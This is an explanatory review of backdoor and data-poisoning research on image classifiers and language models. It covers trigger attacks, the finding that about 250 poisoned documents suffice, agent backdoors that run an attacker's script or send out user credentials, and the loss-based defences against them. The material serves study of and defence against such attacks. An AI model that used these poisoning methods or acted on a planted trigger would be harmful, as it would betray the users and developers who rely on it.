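# Why neural networks learn backdoor triggers so readily

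## What a backdoor is and what needs explaining

A backdoor (or trojan) is a hidden rule in a trained neural network. When a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, the network gives an output that an attacker chose. On other inputs, it behaves normally. The trigger can be a few pixels in the corner of a picture, a phrase in a text, or an object such as a pair of glasses. Attackers usually plant the rule by altering some of the network's training data. Altering a very small part is often enough, sometimes a few dozen examples among hundreds of thousands, and researchers have proposed several competing explanations for this.

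### How a network learns from labelled examples

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. It passes an input through layers of simple units called neurons, and each neuron puts out a number, its activation, that depends on the activations in the layer before. An image classifier ends with one probability for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. In supervised training the network receives inputs $x_i$ together with their correct labels $y_i$. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the network's output $f_\theta(x_i)$ is from the label, and training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the average loss over all $n$ examples small:

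$$\text{average loss}(\theta) = \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

Neural networks are usually trained with stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small random batch of examples, computes which direction to move each parameter to lower the loss on that batch, moves each one slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Some examples affect training more than others. The most common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. The gradient of this loss with respect to the label's score has a magnitude of 0.99 when the label gets a probability of 1%, but only 0.10 when it gets 90%. Misclassified examples therefore have the most influence on each update. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) bases its method on this effect.

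Modern networks are also overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit the training set. Training can therefore bring the loss close to zero even if some of the labels are wrong. To fit a group of mislabelled outliers, a simple linear classifier has to shift its boundary, which causes errors on other examples. An expressive network can memorize the outliers and stay accurate on the rest, as Turner and colleagues note.

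### A red square on 500 images

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs, with 50,000 training images split evenly among ten classes such as horses, ships and dogs. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple attack on it, in which the attacker adds a small red square to a random 1% of the training images (500 images) and changes all their labels to a single class. If that class is "dog", about 50 of the 500 images were dogs to begin with, and the other 450 or so are now mislabelled images of ships, frogs, horses and so on.

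These 500 images are the poisoned examples, meaning training examples that have both the trigger and the attacker's label. Their share of the training set, 1%, is the poisoning rate. The rate depends on the size of the training set as well as the number of poisoned examples, so 500 poisoned images in a training set of five million would be a rate of only 0.01%.

Once the network has begun to recognize ships, it gives "dog" a low probability for a ship with a red square and the label "dog". The loss on that picture is therefore high, and training pushes strongly to reduce it. Raising the probability of "dog" for ships in general would do so, but it would also raise the loss on about 4,950 unaltered ships. Two other kinds of change would conflict much less with those images, and either would fit the training data. The network can memorize this one picture, or it can associate the square itself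 with "dog", which lowers the loss on all 450 mislabelled images together.

In practice, the network associates the red square with the label "dog". It labels a new photograph of a horse "horse", but labels the same photograph "dog" if a red square is pasted in.

Khaddaj and colleagues report figures for several attacks of this general type. In one, with a poisoning rate of 1.5%, the networks classified 86.64% of unaltered validation images correctly, but only 19.90% of the same images with the trigger added. Another attack at the same rate was much weaker, and the networks still classified 49.57% of the triggered images correctly. At a 5% poisoning rate, the two attacks reduced accuracy on triggered images to 12.92% and 10.67% respectively, close to the 10% expected if the networks assigned every image to the same one of the ten classes.

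Two measurements recur throughout the literature. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the network gives the attacker's output. Turner and colleagues leave out images that belong to the target class anyway, since the network should give them that label without any backdoor:

$$\Pr\left[f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

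Here $f_\theta$ is the trained network and $T$ the operation that adds the trigger.

The red-square attack is dirty-label poisoning, which *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines as changing both the input and its label. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker keeps the original label, so a person who checks the data sees a dog labelled "dog". This is harder to do. When Turner and colleagues only added a trigger to correctly labelled images, the attack mostly failed. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned (1,250 images), it exceeded 50% success on only one of the ten classes. The network could predict "dog" from the picture of the dog, so the trigger added little. They then distorted the images slightly, making them hard for a classifier to recognize but not for a person. After this, 75 poisoned images were enough to exceed 50% success on half of the classes.

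The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes clean-label attacks as typically needing more poisoned examples than attacks that change labels, but the number can still be small. The clean-label attack in *Narcissus* (2022) used poisoned examples equal to 0.05% of the training set.

### The first demonstrations

Two groups introduced backdoors into neural networks in 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside company to train a network and then tests it on their own data. They first imagined an attacker who could redesign the network. This attacker would run two networks side by side, one for the normal task and one for the trigger, and merge their outputs. In the customer scenario, the attacker cannot change the design, so they asked whether a single standard network could do both jobs through its parameters alone.

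Gu and colleagues tested backdoors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without the backdoor, and the error on triggered digits, measured against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%.

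The researchers then put a yellow square the size of a sticky note on images of stop signs, and the traffic-sign network classified more than 90% of the altered signs as speed-limit signs. It made the same mistake, with 95% confidence, on a photograph of a real stop sign near their office with a sticky note on it. In the network's last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the image.

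These first attacks poisoned a fairly large share of the training data. Gu and colleagues reported that their digit attack works with 10% of the training set poisoned, and in some runs they had to adjust the training settings to get the error to converge. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used far fewer poisoned examples in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. Their attacker knows neither the network nor the rest of the data and can only add a few examples. They worked with about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. When they added 57 pictures of faces in purple sunglasses, all labeled as the target person, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

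The often-cited figure of five poisoned examples comes from a narrower attack, in which the network learns to misidentify slightly noisy copies of a single photograph. A trigger that works on anybody's face took around 50 poisoned examples.

### Four facts to account for

An explanation of why backdoors are so easy to plant has to cover four observations: a few poisoned examples are enough, accuracy on clean inputs hardly changes, the backdoor works on inputs that were not in the training set, and the network often learns it early in training.

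Turner and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set. Souly and colleagues (2025) needed 250 documents to backdoor language models at each of four sizes. How small these numbers seem depends on what they are compared with. The 57 sunglasses pictures are less than 0.01% of the face collection, but the average person in it has fewer than 500 pictures, so the poisoned ones would make up roughly a tenth of the pictures labeled with a typical target's name.

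Attack success is also a matter of degree, and it depends on the poisoning rate and the trigger. *BackdoorBench* (2024) runs twelve attacks on common image datasets at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. Without a defence, the attack success rate rises with the poisoning rate in most cases. When Turner and colleagues made the trigger in their clean-label attack fainter, 75 poisoned images were no longer enough, but 300 were.

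The second observation is that Turner and colleagues saw no apparent effect on clean accuracy, which stayed at 92% with data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) and 87% without. This is odd if poisoned examples are simply errors, because about 450 wrong labels could have made the network a little worse at ships and frogs. Older poisoning attacks aimed at this sort of general damage, and a drop in test accuracy revealed them. Clean accuracy suffered only when Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of a class. The network then relied completely on the trigger and misclassified that class whenever the trigger was absent.

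Mean accuracy on clean inputs can also hide a larger drop in one class. In BadNets, using a yellow square as the trigger lowered mean accuracy on clean traffic signs only from 90.0% to 89.3%. Using a picture of a bomb lowered the mean to 87.1%, and accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Clean accuracy hardly moves in most results, but there are exceptions.

A network that had merely memorized its poisoned examples would pass the first two tests but be useless to an attacker. A backdoor's trigger must also work on new inputs, which is why researchers measure success on held-out images. This generalization has limits, though they depend more on changes to the trigger than on changes to the rest of the image. *BackdoorBench* moved the patch between training and testing. On CIFAR-10, networks that had learned a patch in one top corner also responded to it in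 the other top corner, but not at the bottom of the image. This pattern disappeared on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

The evidence on timing is the least uniform of the four. In the clean-label experiments of Turner and colleagues, the loss on poisoned examples was similar to the loss on clean ones throughout training, and often substantially smaller. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the loss stayed high until the end of training, so the network relied almost entirely on the trigger to classify those images correctly.

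*BackdoorBench* reports results that support "often" rather than "always". It tested ABL, a defence that picks out suspect examples by their loss early in training, against the Turner attack on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 examples ABL picked out were poisoned. At 5%, none were. The Turner attack is clean-label, so it poisons only images from the target class. That class makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, so the 10% result comes from the extreme case in which the entire class is poisoned.

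### The candidate explanations

There are six proposed explanations, and several of them could be true together. One is that the trigger is a shortcut feature, meaning a feature that predicts the training labels but isn't what the task is about, and that trained networks tend to rely on simple features before complex ones (simplicity bias). A related explanation is that gradient descent fits the trigger early in training, before it has fitted most of the ordinary data.

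One explanation is that a large network has spare capacity for arbitrary behaviour on inputs that normal data never contain. Seddik and Seddik (2026) trace this explanation to work by Manoj and Blum in 2021. Their own paper, *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, points to feature learning, in which a network's internal features adapt to the training data and can thus shift towards the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger is the same kind of feature as those that occur naturally in a dataset, so a network learns it the same way it learns cat ears. A fourth explanation is that the backdoor reuses neurons and pathways the network already has, so the network has to learn little that is new.

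## 250 documents in language models of four sizes

Even a small share of a language model's training data can contain a large number of poisoned examples. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The first and longest stage of its training, pretraining, uses huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can post. Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 0.1% in 2024. But larger models normally train on more text, so a fixed percentage soon becomes an unrealistic amount for an attacker to control. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

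Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team was mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, and their pretraining experiments were then the largest on poisoning.

### Gibberish after a trigger

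The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be roughly optimal, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

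Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model with the backdoor should write normally until the trigger appears and then produce gibberish. According to Anthropic's own account of the study, the researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it easily and test for it straight after pretraining. Many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after further training.

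The measure of gibberish was perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens, where the model gave the probability $p_t$ to the token in position $t$, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{\ln p_1 + \dots + \ln p_T}{T}\right)$$

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text is noticeably worse by then. That threshold is a judgement, but moving it somewhat would not change the result. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

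The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table shows this total as a share of each model's training text, along with the approximate increase in perplexity late in training.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of poison with 250 documents | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
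| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The smallest model had the weakest backdoor, although its poisoning rate was more than 20 times higher than the 13-billion-parameter model's. If the poisoning rate decided the outcome, the 13-billion-parameter model should have had the weakest backdoor.

The backdoors also appeared after similar numbers of poisoned documents. In the runs with 250 documents, perplexity after the trigger stayed flat until about 45% of training (roughly 110 poisoned documents), when it began to rise in the 2-billion-parameter model. In the smallest model, it began to rise at about 75% (roughly 190 documents). With 500 documents, the rise began at about 25% of training in all four models, or after about 125 documents. The runs with 100 documents therefore ended just short of the number at which the backdoor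 appeared in the others. Their failure to produce a backdoor fits a threshold somewhat above 100 documents in this setting and does not suggest that the models resisted the poison.

### Switching from English to German

Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, because the trigger only has to ruin the model's predictions. Souly and colleagues tested a more specific one, in which the model switches from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Full pretraining is expensive, so they continued training the open model Pythia 6.9B from a published checkpoint (a saved intermediate state) halfway through its original training. In each poisoned text, they inserted the trigger at a random place and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

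This allowed them to vary what share of the 1,024 texts in a poisoned batch were poisoned (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch came (every step, every second step or every fifth step). Besides the attack success rate and clean accuracy, the researchers measured near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs containing a phrase similar to the trigger on which the model stayed in English. A low value would mean that the model had learned to respond to something broader than the trigger, such as any odd phrase.

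Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the attack success rate was similar for models that had trained on the same number of poisoned texts. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference, but models needed more poisoned texts when each poisoned batch contained a higher share of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data. Five batches with 10% poison contain as many poisoned texts as one batch with 50%, but they produce five updates instead of one, and each update starts from the parameters that the previous one produced.

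Another of their experiments fits this hypothesis. They trained three Pythia checkpoints on batches of only poisoned texts, and all three had a high attack success rate after four batches. That is about 4,100 texts, far more than 250, but only four updates. In the pretraining runs, poisoned documents were so rare that a batch hardly ever had two of them. The number of poisoned documents was therefore nearly the same as the number of updates that included one, so those runs can't show which number matters. The researchers leave the hypothesis open.

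The three checkpoints came from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into Pythia's original training. The last had trained on about four times as much clean text as the first, but it learned the backdoor just as quickly.

Training on clean data after the poisoning, for at least 1,700 more steps, slowly weakened the backdoor. How fast attack success declined depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. In one comparison, the backdoor that faded faster at first was the stronger one after 3,000 steps. They had only three such mixtures and drew no rule from them. In a separate run with five fully poisoned batches, attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Near-trigger accuracy had dropped somewhat during the poisoning but soon returned almost to 1, so this backdoor became more precise as it weakened.

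### Fine-tuning, and where the poison sits

Fine-tuning is a shorter stage of training that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the backdoor worked, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The models still refused when the trigger was missing or slightly different.

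The design of this test somewhat favours the finding that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant. The examples most likely to conflict with the backdoor are harmful requests with refusals, and every dataset contained only as many of these as poisoned examples. Only the number of harmless requests increased.

Results from GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that OpenAI's customers can fine-tune over the internet, were similar. For the switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. As a share, that is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these runs, where $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the dataset:

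$$\text{attack success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Solving it for the number of examples that gives a success rate $a$ yields

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\ln(n/2) - \ln\ln(1/a)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The formula depends on the dataset's size, $n$, only through a double logarithm. For a success rate of 80%, the number of poisoned examples, $\beta$, grows from about 32 to 37 as $n$ grows from 1,000 to 100,000. Both values are lower than the 50 to 90 examples that the runs needed, perhaps because the published coefficients are rounded, so the slow growth is more informative than the values themselves. According to the paper, other formulas would also fit the same data. Still, if the attack needed a fixed percentage of the data, the larger dataset would require 100 times as many poisoned examples, whereas the formula gives about a sixth more.

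Training settings had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. Lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) of GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

Attacks on Llama also depended on where the poisoned examples appeared in the data, and worked best when they were spread evenly. If they all came at the beginning, later clean training weakened the backdoor, and 100,000 clean examples removed almost all of it. If they all came at the end, 100 or more worked well at a constant learning rate. But with only 20 poisoned examples, a backdoor remained when they came first and did not form when they came last. More clean training beforehand also raised the number of poisoned examples needed at the end. Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but they suspect that fine-tuning on harmless requests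 moves the model's weights to values from which the backdoor is harder to learn.

This is the clearest exception in their own data to the claim that clean examples hardly matter. It also differs from the Pythia result, where earlier clean text had no such effect. The reason may be that pretraining text is far more varied than a fine-tuning set, but nobody has tested this directly.

### Why clean text dilutes so little

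The arithmetic of gradient descent explains part of the result. Suppose that training goes through the data once, in batches of $B$ examples with learning rate $\eta$, and that $N$ examples are poisoned. Each poisoned example contributes its gradient $g_i$ to one update, so their combined contribution to the parameters is

$$-\frac{\eta}{B}\left(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N\right)$$

The number of clean examples does not appear in this account. Adding clean text moves the poisoned documents further apart, but the model still trains on every one of them. The account is simplified, since real optimizers rescale their updates and each gradient depends on all the training before it. Still, it shows that to protect a model, clean text would have to reverse the effect of one poisoned document before the next arrives.

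About 48 million tokens of clean text separated one poisoned document from the next in the 600-million-parameter model's training data, compared with about a billion in the 13-billion-parameter model's. Almost none of this text would contain the trigger, so little of it would directly weaken the link between trigger and gibberish. If forgetting is roughly logarithmic, as in the Pythia run, a gap 20 times as long also causes much less than 20 times as much forgetting.

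Fine-tuning on text that conflicts with the attacker's behaviour lowers the attack success rate much more than fine-tuning on ordinary text. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and its attack success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. These examples did not contain the trigger, but they trained the models to answer in English where German would have been natural.

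The share of poison should matter more when clean and poisoned data compete over the same predictions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage instead of a backdoor. They pretrained language models on partly corrupted text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity $\Delta$ approximately followed a power law in the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$:

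$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ varied with model size and training time. The percentage is the natural measure for this kind of harm. A backdoor largely avoids the competition because it applies only when the trigger is present.

Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor by themselves but created a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. If every example has both the trigger and the attacker's output, a model can learn to give that output always, or to link it to another feature the examples share. Clean examples share the task and format but lack the trigger, so training on them as well teaches the model to link the output to the trigger. The effect occurred in language models and in an image classifier.

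Model size and training text grew together in the main comparison by Souly and colleagues, so it cannot rule out that clean text dilutes the poison and larger models compensate by learning more from each example. Their other runs separate the two factors. In the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents with half, normal and double amounts of text. That is only a fourfold range, but the fine-tuning runs covered a hundredfold range with model size fixed. Most of the result can therefore be explained without assuming that larger models learn more from each example.

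Model size may still have an effect. Perplexity began to rise after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the two largest models and after about 150 or more in the smallest. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a much stronger effect of size. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, at the same poisoning rate of 0.1%, and then trained them as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a script from the attacker's server when a certain kind of file path appeared in the request. A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The final success rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest.

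### How far the number 250 carries

Later experiments mostly support the importance of the number of poisoned examples, but the number needed varies widely. *The 'Sure' Trap*, a fine-tuning study from November 2025, reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed far more poisoned examples in *SilentCall*. Their backdoor made an agent send out a user's credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor never reached their criterion of 90% attack success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data. Reaching the criterion became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and success showed no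 steady relation to the poisoned share. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this experiment tested dilution over a narrower range than the one on Llama.

Near the threshold, the attack's success depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, yet their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. Clean examples helped keep the backdoor from activating without its trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successfully poisoned models activated the backdoor on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When there were more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

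Attack success depends on which poisoned examples are used as well as how many. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) varied only the choice of poisoned examples, keeping their number, the model and the clean data the same. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. Most researchers choose poisoned examples at random, so a threshold such as 250 describes a typical selection, and an attacker who chose them carefully might need fewer.

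*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a direct counterexample, a fine-tuning attack on the model Gemma-3 whose effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The paper measured how often the model mentioned the specific things that the poison encouraged it to mention. The dependence on percentage would be less surprising if such mentions can appear in answers to ordinary prompts, because clean answers would then compete with them directly.

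Hu and colleagues ran the hardest test of the number 250. Their attack often worked when poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training text, but with 250 documents it failed completely at all three model sizes. With 2,500 documents, the highest final success rate was 1.4%, even counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 0.6% in the small model, 20.8% in the medium and 0.8% in the large. These are single runs, and each model was trained on a different amount of text, but the success rates do not follow either the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text.

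Several differences from the gibberish experiment could explain the failure. Hu and colleagues tried to elicit a specific command in a realistic task and tested for it after three further stages of clean training, while Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining. Going by the published rates, Hu and colleagues' documents were also shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680 in the gibberish experiment. Their 2,500 documents therefore had about 500,000 tokens in total, compared with about 420,000 in the 250 documents that had been enough for gibberish. Document length alone therefore does not explain the failure, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the harder behaviour from that of the later training.

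Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a narrow set of behaviours, and they pretrained no model larger than 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data.

The figure of 250 also counts only documents that are already in the training set. Text that an attacker posts online gets there only if a web crawler collects it and the developers' filters keep it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed a method for estimating how much malicious text survives these steps, and concluded that public comment sections and similar discussion pages are a feasible route. The number of posts needed to get 250 documents into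 a training set depends on the crawler and the filters, which the pretraining experiments did not include.

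## Loss curves of nine attacks: poisoned examples are learned first

Two measures of how easily a network learns a backdoor are how many poisoned examples it needs and how early in training it fits them. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tracked the loss on poisoned and clean images separately and found that networks fit the poisoned ones first. Other results suggest that this order depends on how common and how strong the trigger is.

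### Near zero after two epochs

Li and colleagues trained WideResNet-16-1, a small image classifier with 16 layers, on nine versions of CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the images poisoned by a different attack. A classifier that gives all ten classes the same probability has a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, so training starts near that value. For all nine attacks, the average loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean images during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). For six attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs.

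| Attack | Trigger | Attack success rate | Poisoned loss almost zero after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small grid pattern | 100% | Yes |
| Trojan | Watermark | 100% | Yes |
| Blend | Random pixels mixed into the image | 100% | Yes |
| Dynamic | Pattern that varies between images | 100% | Yes |
| CL | Grid pattern plus a slight distortion | 99.83% | Yes |
| DFST | Change of image style | 99.76% | Yes |
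| SIG | Wave pattern across the image | 99.46% | No |
| LBA | Pattern found by optimization | 99.13% | No |
| FC | Distortion found by optimization | 88.52% | No |

Li and colleagues concluded that networks learn stronger attacks faster. The three slowly learned attacks do have the lowest success rates, but eight of the nine rates lie within one percentage point of each other. Only FC has a clearly lower rate, so the evidence for their conclusion is weak.

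They argue that networks learn the backdoor quickly because it is the easier task. An ordinary dataset contains difficult images that take many epochs to fit, while an attack adds a direct link between one pattern and one label. Learning the easier task first is an example of simplicity bias. They also argue that a trigger has to be easy to learn, because a difficult one would fail or require far more poisoned examples.

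### What an average can hide

The average loss on poisoned images can be near zero even when the network has not fitted all of them. Suppose that 4,900 of 5,000 poisoned images have a loss of 0.01 and the other 100 have a loss of 3. The average is 0.07, but the network gives the attacker's label a probability of only 5% on those 100 images. Li and colleagues point out that this matters for anyone trying to remove a backdoor by deleting low-loss images. The Trojan and Dynamic attacks can succeed with 50 or 100 poisoned images, so the high-loss ones that remain could be enough to create the backdoor.

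Individual clean images also vary around their average loss. Some are easy to learn, and many of these also have a low loss after about 20 epochs. At that point in ordinary training with the BadNets attack, only 26% of the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss were poisoned, though this is more than the 10% expected from a random selection.

A low loss on poisoned images also doesn't prove that the network has learned the trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained a small classifier on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the label 7, together with correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network could fit the poisoned digits by their shapes and ignore the patch. It classified only 9.8% of test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 when the patch was added to them. After the researchers added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training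 data, the rate was 60.5%.

In a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, clean images of the other classes largely prevent this way of fitting the poisoned images. The high success rates at the end of training also confirm that the nine backdoors formed. The loss curves show when the networks fitted the poisoned images. The trigger may have begun to work on new images somewhat later.

### Holding the loss at 0.5

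Li and colleagues used the difference in speed to build a defence, which also serves as a test of their claim. During the first 20 epochs, they changed the training objective for each example with loss $\ell$:

$$\text{training objective} = \begin{cases} \ell & \text{if } \ell > 0.5 \\ -\ell & \text{if } \ell < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Above the threshold, training lowers the loss as usual. Below it, training raises the loss, which Li and colleagues call local gradient ascent. Clean images therefore tend to stay near the threshold of 0.5, where the network gives the labelled class a probability of about 61%. Poisoned images get the same upward push, but Li and colleagues argue that the loss on these images falls fast enough to escape it.

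After epoch 20, the defence isolates the 1% of training images with the lowest loss. Local gradient ascent raised the share of these images that were poisoned from 26% to 100% in the BadNets test, from 89% to 100% on a set of traffic signs, and from 21% to 100% on a 12-class part of the photo collection ImageNet. Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 worked equally well. This is good evidence that networks treat poisoned and clean images differently, although the sharp separation appears under a training objective designed to widen the gap in their losses.

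In the last stage of training, the defence raises the loss on the isolated images to make the network unlearn the trigger. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 (the nine above and one more), the mean success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, while mean clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. The defence worked least well against the tenth attack, which combines features of existing objects and still succeeded 29.8% of the time.

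About 4,500 poisoned images remained in the training data throughout. When Li and colleagues instead deleted the 500 isolated images and trained a new network on the rest, the BadNets attack still succeeded every time. The remaining nine tenths of the poisoned images were enough to create the backdoor, yet raising the loss on the other tenth disabled it. This suggests that the network learned a single rule about the trigger that covers all the poisoned images, rather than memorizing each one separately.

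The defence also worked at a poisoning rate of 1%. The success rate of BadNets fell from 99.5% to 3.0%, and that of Dynamic from 99.9% to 13.4%. These figures don't show how many of the 500 isolated images were poisoned, but unlearning mostly clean images would probably not have removed the backdoors. The isolation step can fail completely, as it did against the Turner attack at a 5% poisoning rate in *BackdoorBench*.

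### Simple, or just common?

The poisoning rate of 10% in the main experiment means 5,000 images, as many as the CIFAR-10 training images of horses or ships, so the networks saw the trigger as often as any one kind of object. Horses vary in colour, pose and background, while a fixed patch looks the same every time, so the trigger would probably be easier to learn even if both were equally common. But the trigger is also more common than many of the features that help to recognize horses, because those appear in only some of the horse pictures. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the speed at which networks learn the trigger comes from its simplicity.

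The curves for the two clean-label attacks, SIG and CL, are harder to interpret because the 5,000 poisoned images make up the entire target class. The poisoned curve shows the loss on that class, and the clean curve shows the loss on the other nine. There are no trigger-free images of the target class left for comparison.

A network encounters the trigger more often at higher poisoning rates. It processes 10,000 triggered images in two epochs at a 10% rate, in 20 epochs at 1%, and in 200 epochs at 0.1%. Li and colleagues trained their networks without a defence for 100 epochs. When they repeated the BadNets attack at 1%, 5% and 10%, the loss on poisoned images fell faster at higher rates.

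*BackdoorBench* varied both the poisoning rate and the strength of the trigger, using a different network and three attacks. The loss usually fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, and increasing either the poisoning rate or the trigger strength made it fall faster. These results give some support to both explanations. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) also lists the share of poisoned examples and the size of the trigger among the factors that determine whether an attack succeeds.

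The benchmark's measurements of gradients help to explain why. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate, the average gradient over the training set is

$$\bar g = \varepsilon\,\bar g_{\text{poisoned}} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\bar g_{\text{clean}}$$

For the Blend attack, individual poisoned images had larger gradients than clean ones, especially in early epochs. Their gradients were also more consistent with each other, as measured by the squared mean of a parameter's gradient divided by its variance across examples. Poisoned images all push the network towards the same class, while the gradients of clean images partly cancel out because they push it towards ten different classes. But the poisoned gradient is multiplied by the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$. At a rate of 0.1%, each poisoned image still had a large effect, but there were too few of them to dominate the updates.

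The benchmark also counted how often a network classified a training image correctly in one epoch and wrongly in the next. Poisoned images had fewer such reversals than clean ones only when the poisoning rate and trigger strength were both high enough.

### An earlier study found the opposite order

Three years before Anti-Backdoor Learning, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) reported in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* that early in training, networks are more accurate on clean examples than on corrupted ones. They found this in four settings, including a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 with a network from the WideResNet-16 family that Li and colleagues later used.

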